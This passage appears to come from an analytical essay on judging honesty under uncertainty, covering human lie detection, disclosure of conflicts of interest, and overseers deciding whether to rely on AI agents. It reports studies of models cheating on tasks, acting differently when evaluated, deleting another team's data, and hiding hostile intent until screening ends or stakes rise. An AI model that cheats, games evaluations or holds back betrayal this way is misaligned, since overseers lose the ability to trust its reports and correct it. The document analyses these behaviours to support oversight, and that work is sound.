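Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers what share of senders were honest. Outside such games, people have to rely on their own estimates. Psychologists have studied what people assume about a source's motives, what changes those assumptions, and whether the change affects what people do. Many of these studies record only how much people say they trust a source. But an opportunist can mislead a receiver just as much if the receiver reports less trust and still takes the same advice, so only studies that record decisions measure the opportunist's power to mislead directly.

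### How honest people assume others are

Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well, because most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. But an observer whose prior fits the population will greatly overestimate the honesty of those few.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. They believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so they would believe 57% of what they heard if half of all statements were true. People may presume honesty more strongly in daily life, since asking them to look for lies gives them a reason to be suspicious.

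Because the judges did better on truths than on lies, their accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for this. With p as the share of true statements, Bond and DePaulo's averages give

accuracy = 0.61 × p + 0.47 × (1 − p)

The table also shows how often someone who believed everything would be right, and what Bayes' rule implies about an accusation of lying.

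| Share of statements that are true | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything | Chance that a statement judged false is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 57% | 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 12% |

When more than about 55% of statements are true, people make fewer mistakes by believing everything than by judging each statement. When 90% are true, the judges are wrong 40% of the time, mostly because they reject truths. A liar has a 53% chance of fooling the judges, whatever the share of true statements.

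These judgments are weak evidence. When a judge calls a statement false, the odds that it is a lie rise by a factor of only 1.2, whereas an alarm from the detector in the honeypot example triples the odds. A receiver who judges honesty by a speaker's manner therefore relies almost entirely on prior beliefs.

The formula assumes that judges don't become more suspicious when lies are more common. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, both for people in the conversation and for those who only watched. Judges who adjusted their prior to the actual share of truths would have been most accurate when nearly all statements were true or nearly all were false, so these judges probably adjusted little.

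Some natural ways of checking honesty don't help much. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest speaker with a lot at stake can look deceptive too. Levine reports that merely seeing someone questioned makes observers more likely to believe the answers, but no better at judging whether they are true. Strategic questions can improve accuracy, but outside the laboratory people usually discover lies later, through evidence or a confession.

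Senders seem to have a fair idea of how often lies succeed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's subjects expected receivers to believe 51% of their false videos, close to the 53% of lies that were believed in Bond and DePaulo's data. Distrustful people may be no harder to fool than others, since *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found no evidence that people's general level of trust predicts which statements they judge to be true.

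### Telling people what a chatbot wants

An experimenter can try to change a receiver's prior over types by describing the sender's motives. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind with AI, in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The experimenters told some participants that the chatbot cared about them, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it would try to deceive them. The description did not affect how the chatbot worked. About half of the participants used GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, and the others used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

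Participants were much more willing to believe that the chatbot was caring than that it was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it was caring believed what they were told, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The paper's supplementary data give the following average ratings for GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 7.

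| Statement | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Participants who had heard that GPT-3 was manipulative rated it as less trustworthy than those who had heard that it had no motives, but the two groups were about equally willing to recommend it. The differences in helpfulness were not statistically significant. ELIZA's trust ratings were close to 2 whatever participants had heard about it, so a kind description did not make up for its poor conversation.

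People's beliefs about motives were also associated with how the tone of their conversations changed. When people concluded that GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative over time. When they concluded that it was caring, its replies became more positive, but only on one of two measures of sentiment, and their own messages showed no clear trend. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which a user's tone shapes the chatbot's replies, which then confirm the user's belief. If so, a receiver's prior partly creates the evidence that seems to support it. But the researchers grouped people in these comparisons by what they concluded, not by what they had been told, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the suspicion.

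The chatbots were not trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment could not test whether suspicion protected people. Orchinik and Rand (2026) came closer to testing this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, where they instructed language models to change the political attitudes of 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the second. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue.

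Without the warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the model argued for. The warning reduced this shift by 48%. Measuring only trust would have missed this effect, because people's stated trust in generative AI fell by less than one point more with the warning than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This made no significant difference, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

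These results mostly concern attitudes. Participants in the first experiment also chose which of two organizations should receive $100, but that choice made up only a fifth of the combined score, and Orchinik and Rand do not report it separately. The study tested the warning only with models used to persuade, and the warning might also make people resist an honest adviser.

Stated trust can also be a poor predictor of decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to side with experts, then talked to an AI and decided again. Between 38% and 44% switched away from the experts in every condition, however warm or personalized the AI was. People who thought the AI was more competent were somewhat more likely to switch. So were people with higher AI literacy, which suggests that knowing more about AI does not make people as cautious as an explicit warning does. The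 study varied the AI's manner but not its apparent motives.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

Professional advisers often have to disclose their conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive the advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Their subjects estimated the value of coins in jars that they could see only from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the subject's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

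In one experiment, clients who learned that their adviser benefited from high estimates discounted the advice, but too little. The advisers knew about the disclosure and exaggerated more. Disclosure made the clients' estimates worse and left the advisers better off. Suppose, for example, that disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to a suggestion and the client to subtract another $2. The client's estimate is then $2 higher than without disclosure.

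Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from clients, or they may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. In either case, the clients knew their adviser was biased but misjudged how a biased adviser behaves after disclosure. Kartik's receivers avoid this mistake because they can predict the exaggeration and subtract it.

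Later evidence is mixed. Cain and colleagues again found that disclosure had harmful effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that advisers did not regard deception as more acceptable after disclosure. Both sets of experiments recorded the advice and what people did with it, so they are better evidence of how much advisers can mislead people than a survey of trust would be.

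### After people have been deceived

Psychologists have often deceived participants in experiments, and research on this practice shows how deception affects a receiver's later beliefs. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, reviewed the research to decide whether economists should keep their ban on deceiving participants. In one of the studies, of 255 students, being deceived in a single experiment made students expect deception in other experiments.

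Participants grew more suspicious as deception became more common in psychology experiments. The share of articles in a leading social psychology journal whose studies used deception rose from 16% in 1961 to 47% in 1971. In conformity experiments, which test whether people go along with a group, about 10% of participants reported suspicion until the mid-1960s, and 40% to 60% did between 1967 and 1973.

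Suspicion also affected behaviour. In 10 of 14 conformity studies, suspicious participants conformed less than the others, and no study found that they conformed more. Most of the differences were medium or large. However, researchers asked about suspicion only after the task, so some participants who had resisted the group for other reasons may have explained their behaviour as suspicion.

The loss of trust was fairly specific. Participants who learned that an experiment had deceived them expected to be more suspicious of future experiments, but they were no less likely to agree that psychologists are trustworthy and honest. Orchinik and Rand's participants also became harder to persuade without losing trust in AI generally. A broad question about trust may miss a change in the receiver's prior about a particular kind of encounter.

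People may also hide their suspicions. In two experiments, participants received information about the study from someone secretly working with the researchers. When the researchers later asked participants whether they had known anything in advance, about 30% to 80% lied, depending on the condition.

Warnings had less effect than experience. Telling participants that an experiment might involve deception usually changed their behaviour little, while telling them that it would, or revealing its true purpose, did change it. Finney, whom Ortmann and Hertwig cite, suggested that vague warnings only repeated what participants already believed. A general warning worked better in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, perhaps because it told many users something they had never considered, that someone could instruct a chatbot to persuade them.

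Suspicion can do harm when a message is genuine. Ortmann and Hertwig describe an experiment in which a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five other participants said they had suspected the researchers of staging it. Some of them had learned about deceptive experiments in psychology courses.

### Language models as receivers

Language models now read advertisements, advice and messages from other AI systems, and some of this text is meant to mislead them. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take a source's motives into account. The models read short scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine in which a speaker recommended a product to a listener. The scenarios varied the speaker's relationship to the listener and the speaker's reward, which ranged from nothing to a large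 payment. Each model rated the product, the speaker's goodwill and the speaker's incentive. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate the product rating implied by the model's other two ratings.

For four leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, the actual and implied ratings correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.72. When Wu and colleagues gave three of the models the text of sponsored segments from 300 YouTube videos, all the correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to at most about 0.31.

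These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent, not whether they are correct. A model that treated nearly every advertiser as benevolent could be perfectly consistent and still recommend bad products.

AI models that judge whether statements are true can lean towards belief or disbelief. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models presumed honesty more than people do, although reasoning models did so less than other models. But in a study described in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, an AI correctly identified 85.8% of lies and only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of truths and lies, its accuracy would be 53%, almost the same as Bond and DePaulo's human judges. If 90% of the statements were true, Park and Levine's formula gives an accuracy of 26% for the AI and 60% for the human judges. The AI did lean towards belief when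 judging statements about friends outside an interrogation.

A model that detects a problem does not always act on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in more than a million trials. The models reliably spotted fabricated statistics presented in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some noted in their reasoning that the figures were fabricated but still endorsed the source.

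In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured how advice affects models' decisions. They gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks based on real hazards. The models had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, instructed either to help or to mislead them, gave advice.

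Hostile advice reduced the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The models could usually tell the two apart when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated hostile advisers' recommendations −0.47 on average and helpful advisers' recommendations 0.54. They still followed much of the hostile advice, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to naive trust.

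The researchers tried two remedies. One was a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", which kept the adviser's arguments away from the parts of the system that judged the recommended action and chose an alternative. The next table combines the average changes they report.

| | Success with hostile advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
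| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser | 71% | 71% |

The harness prevented most of the harm, but it also gave up most of the benefit of good advice, so its results were close to those of a model working alone. Its formulas explain why. The harness scores the adviser's usefulness from 0 to 1. If this score starts at 0.5, then after one recommendation that the model values at v, the score becomes

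0.5 + v × |v| ÷ 4

When the adviser and the model prefer different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if this score exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the first recommendation must have a value of at least 0.9, far above the 0.54 average for helpful advice. The shopping and coding tasks each involved only one decision, so an adviser had no chance to build a reputation.

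On these averages, a model with the harness does better than an unprotected one only when more than about 32% of advisers are hostile. For the warning prompt, the threshold is about 46%.

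## How an overseer can set priors and act on them

Anyone deciding whether to use Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness needs to estimate what share of advisers are hostile. An *overseer*, meaning a receiver who also sets the terms on which agents report, should base this estimate on evidence and not raise it just to be safe. Wanting to avoid losses is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that an adviser is hostile.

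### Beliefs and policies

The objection is correct about beliefs, but an overseer can be cautious without changing what it believes. It can choose how sure it must be before it accepts a report, how much depends on each decision, what evidence it demands, which agents it admits and whether it tells them its prior.

The loan example shows why it helps to keep the two apart. As before, 30% of cases are good, accepting a good one gains 1, and opportunists call every case good. Suppose that accepting a bad case now loses 9. The overseer should then rely on a "good" report only if it is true at least 90% of the time:

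0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h)) ≥ 0.9

This requires the probability of honesty, h, to be at least 20/21, or about 0.952. More generally, if p is the share of good cases and a wrong acceptance costs L times what a right one gains, the rule is

h ≥ 1 − p ÷ ((1 − p) × L)

An overseer who is 99% sure that an agent is honest should rely on it here, and will gain an average of 0.237 per case. If a wrong acceptance lost 99 times as much as a correct one gains, the rule would require 99.6% confidence, and the same overseer should refuse without changing its belief. If it instead lowered its estimate to 90% to avoid the larger risk, it would also refuse the cases with less at stake, and lose the average gain of 0.237 on each. Exaggerating trust leads to a larger loss. If the evidence supports 80% and the overseer acts as if it supported 96%, it loses an average of 0.96 per case.

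The overseer still has to use judgement about strategies that nobody has seen yet, because past evidence is of little help with them. Giving such a strategy a probability of zero is not a neutral choice, since it means being certain that no agent will use it. The overseer also has to judge how its own policy can change agents' behaviour, and update its beliefs to match. For example, if regular checks make lying unprofitable, the overseer has good reason to believe more of what agents tell it.

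The next table compares six choices.

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give some weight to every plausible hostile strategy | Unlimited trust in a clean record | Honest agents may never qualify for the largest decisions | The list includes the strategy the agent really uses |
| Estimate lie rates separately for each level of stakes | Mistaking routine honesty for honesty under temptation | Many checked cases at high stakes | The overseer knows which cases matter to the agent |
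| Start with small stakes | Large early losses | Delay, and a large risk at the end | The agent cares about later decisions |
| Demand fuller reports | Tests that let through as many bad cases as the overseer will tolerate | Good cases that agents cannot prove | The overseer will refuse anything less |
| Keep the prior private | Evidence tailored to the overseer's beliefs | Honest agents must guess what will suffice | Agents play safe and cannot work out the prior |
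| Screen agents before admitting them | Reliance on a poor pool of agents | Honest agents who fail by accident | Opportunists behave during screening as they would later |

### Leaving room for late betrayal

Suppose an overseer starts out 90% sure that an agent is honest. The overseer gives a 5% chance that the agent lies at random about half of all bad cases, and a 5% chance that it tells the truth until a large decision and then lies. A long clean record rules out the random liar but cannot separate the other two types, so the probability of honesty rises to 94.7% and stays there. This is below the threshold in the 0.952 rule, so the overseer should not take the agent's word on the large decision, however long the record gets. If the overseer had not considered the type that lies only at the large decision, it would have become almost certain of honesty and accepted the agent's word.

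A difference of one percentage point in the starting figures can change the decision. With 91% on honesty and 4% on late betrayal, the ceiling is 95.8%, and the overseer should accept. No amount of routine good behaviour can show which starting figures are right, so an overseer this close to the threshold would do better to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's character.

An overseer can cover many versions of late betrayal with only a small increase in the maximum number of mistakes it could make. Suppose it divides a 10% weight equally among twenty possible dates, leaving 0.5% for each. By the −log μ bound, the maximum number of periods in which the overseer gives less than even odds to what the agent does rises only from 3 to 7, though one of those periods could be the decisive one.

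### Lie rates that change with the stakes

Most of Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers applied an average lie rate to every period, and an overseer could make the same mistake and lose much more by it. Suppose 20% of agents are hostile, and these agents lie about 10% of bad cases when the decision is routine but all of them when it is large. An overseer who uses the 10% figure throughout will expect false "good" reports on 2% of bad cases. This is below the 4.8% limit under the 0.952 rule, so the overseer relies on the agents at once, expecting to gain 0.17 per large case but actually losing 0.96.

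An overseer who understands the pattern can still learn from routine cases, as long as hostile agents sometimes lie about them. The table shows how many truthful reports of bad routine cases it takes to raise the probability that the agent is honest from 80% to 95.2%. Truthful reports of good cases don't count, because an agent that wants acceptance has no reason to lie about them.

| Hostile agents' lie rate on routine bad cases | Truthful reports needed |
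|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 1% | 161 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

The alternative is to measure conduct at high stakes directly. If an overseer checks 62 independent, high-stakes bad cases and finds no false reports, it can reject a lie rate of 4.8% or more at the usual 5% significance level. Few overseers see that many large decisions, and a hostile agent might lie in only some of them. The overseer also has to sort cases by their value to the agent, which may differ from their value to the overseer. For example, a hostile agent could be waiting for an approval that the overseer considers minor.

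### How fast the stakes should rise

An overseer that can't tell who will betray it can still control how much harm each betrayal does. In the model by Atakan and colleagues, the manufacturer plays the overseer's role and watches the actions of a retailer that may be biased. The state is 0 or 1, and a biased retailer wants its action to exceed the state by b.

A biased retailer that behaves well now gives up b² times the current stake. One that acts on its bias gets no more useful advice, which costs it a quarter of the next stake. These are equal when

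next stake = 4b² × current stake

so the stakes should grow by a factor of 4b² each period. They quadruple when b is 1, and they should shrink when b is below one half, because small biases need little restraint. The paper's formulas give the following path for four decisions when b is 1 and the retailer is 90% likely to be biased. Each row assumes that the retailer has behaved well so far.

| Decision | Share of total stakes | Probability that the retailer is biased | Chance that it acts on its bias now |
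|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Good behaviour in the first three decisions lowers the probability of bias to 50%. But three quarters of the stakes depend on the fourth, when a biased retailer no longer needs to protect its credibility. Starting small reduces the manufacturer's average loss by only about 10%, from 1.15 with a single decision to 1.04. An overseer who needed 95% confidence that the agent was unbiased would refuse to make the fourth decision. But an agent that foresaw the refusal would lose its reason to behave well in the third.

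This schedule is not designed to expose biased retailers early. If the manufacturer learned the retailer's type at the start, its average loss would be about 1.13, because communication with a biased retailer would break down immediately. An overseer who mainly wants to find and remove hostile agents would need a different schedule.

Atakan and colleagues also find that both sides do best when the stakes are spread over as many periods as possible, but their calculation leaves out the losses from delay. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, studied gradual trust when one side doesn't know how trustworthy the other is. They found, in theory and in experiments, that gradual trust sometimes leaves the two sides with less in total than a simple choice between full trust and none. If the agent is honest, an overseer that starts with small stakes gives up most of the gains from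 the early decisions.

Low-stakes tasks are a useful test of an agent only if its conduct on them predicts its conduct when the stakes are high. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses a dataset of 8,993 tasks to test whether an AI model trained to cheat where little harm results will also cheat where much more could. If it does, an overseer should take minor cheating seriously. But a clean record on minor tasks still wouldn't be reassuring, because a model could cheat only when the stakes are high.

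### Fuller reports from less credible sources

In the central bank example, lower credibility forced the leader to order a more accurate report. An overseer who can inspect how an agent tests its cases can benefit more by requiring accuracy directly than by waiting for mistrust to produce it.

Suppose an agent with credibility χ chooses the test and reports "good" whenever it can alter the result. If 30% of cases are good and a wrong acceptance brings a loss of 9, the agent's best test lets through just enough bad cases to leave the overseer with no gain. The table compares this with a rule that the test must be fully accurate.

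| Credibility χ | Bad cases passed by the agent's preferred test | Overseer's average gain with that test | Overseer's average gain with a fully accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 2.8% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 96% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Below 95.2% | None would be accepted | 0 | 0 |

The overseer gains only when it demands more accuracy than it needs to break even and is committed to refusing anything less. But an agent could offer a test slightly better than the one it prefers, and the overseer would then do better to accept a passing case than to reject it. If agents expect the overseer to accept such offers, none will offer full accuracy. A rule fixed in advance, which the person handling the case cannot waive, makes the refusal more believable.

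Full accuracy may also be slow, expensive or impossible. An honest agent who has a good case but can't prove it will lose. Demanding fuller reports also helps less if the overseer penalizes agents for how their reports sound, because honest agents may then avoid conclusions that make them look biased, as Morris's adviser does.

### Whether to reveal the prior

Keeping its prior secret is more useful to an overseer that cannot dictate the test. Suppose the overseer thinks 30% of cases are good, and a fully credible agent knows only that the overseer's estimate is between 20% and 40%. An agent that wants to be sure of persuading the overseer will design its test for 20%, as Kosterina's cautious sender does. The test then passes 2.8% of bad cases, rather than the 4.8% it would pass if the agent knew the exact estimate, and the overseer gains 0.125 per case instead of nothing. The overseer would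 gain more than twice as much from a fully accurate test.

If an overseer keeps its prior secret, an agent that would rather gamble on the overseer being trusting may offer a worse test. An overseer that makes many similar decisions also can't expect its prior to stay secret for long, because agents can learn from past decisions. If an agent can tell from each acceptance or rejection whether the prior is above or below some figure, five decisions are enough to narrow a 20-point range to less than one point.

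An overseer can hide its prior and still publish its standard of evidence. It can state the error rate it will tolerate in a test without saying how common it thinks good cases are, so honest agents know what evidence to prepare.

### Which agents to admit

An overseer can also raise h by screening the agents it listens to. Suppose 80% of applicants are honest and all of them pass the screening test. For 95.2% of those who pass to be honest, the test has to reject at least 80% of opportunists. If it wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants, it has to reject at least 82% of opportunists, and the overseer loses whatever the rejected honest applicants would have contributed.

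A hostile agent that recognizes the screening will behave well until it is over. If every hostile agent does this, all agents pass and h stays at 80%. An overseer therefore needs to know how often hostile agents fail the test, which is usually the hardest figure to find.

### Where the numbers come from

The probability of honesty that the rule requires depends on the share of good cases and the cost of a wrong acceptance. An overseer can estimate the share from past cases that it checked, and the cost depends on what the overseer values. Modest errors in either can change the decision. If 20% of cases are good instead of 30%, the required probability is 97.2%, and if 40% are good it is 92.6%. With the share at 30%, doubling the cost of a wrong acceptance to 18 raises the required probability to 97.6%.

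The probability of honesty is harder to estimate. A natural starting point is how often similar agents have misbehaved. For AI models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, provides such rates. One of its benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

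The last column of the table supposes that a model would call a bad case good as often as it cheated in these tests.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that "good" would be true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 41% |

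On that assumption, the first three models would meet the 90% standard and the others would not. But the estimates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a "good" from that model could be true anywhere from 85% to 97% of the time. An overseer can't tell from such a small test whether to rely on the model.

A low rate may also become less reassuring as models take on more important work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. In the loan example, a false report rate of 0.8% is acceptable when a mistake costs 9 times the gain, but not when it costs more than about 54 times the gain.

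### Why a cheating rate is not a probability of type

Many different types of model can produce the same average cheating rate, so a rate of 4% does not mean that there is a 4% chance of facing a dishonest model. Suppose one model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, while another cheats at random in 4% of runs in every scenario. Both average 4%, but in a new task that resembles the one bad scenario, the first model will almost certainly cheat, while the second still has only a 4% chance of cheating.

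Models' conduct depends on the situation. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits flaws in a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models once on each of 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. The models were the same throughout, so an overseer who treated the cheating rate as the probability that a model is of a certain type would have reached very different conclusions depending on the instructions used.

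How often an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer who tested such agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

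The choice of test can also produce an unusually high figure. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one test. Anthropic warns that differences between models in its own audits may partly reflect whether the auditors found the set-up most likely to make each model fail. A model that cheated only outside evaluations would score zero, and Anthropic adds that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

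The measured rate can also differ from the actual rate because detection is imperfect. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, used a language model to look for cheating in records of other models' work, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency, NIST, likewise describes its figures as what its tool detected, not as an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

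An overseer can still use a low cheating rate as evidence about type. To raise the probability of honesty from 80% to the required 95.2%, an honest model has to be five times as likely as a hostile one to produce that rate. If a hostile model would recognize the test and cheat just as rarely, the probability should stay at 80%, even after a measured rate of 0.8%.
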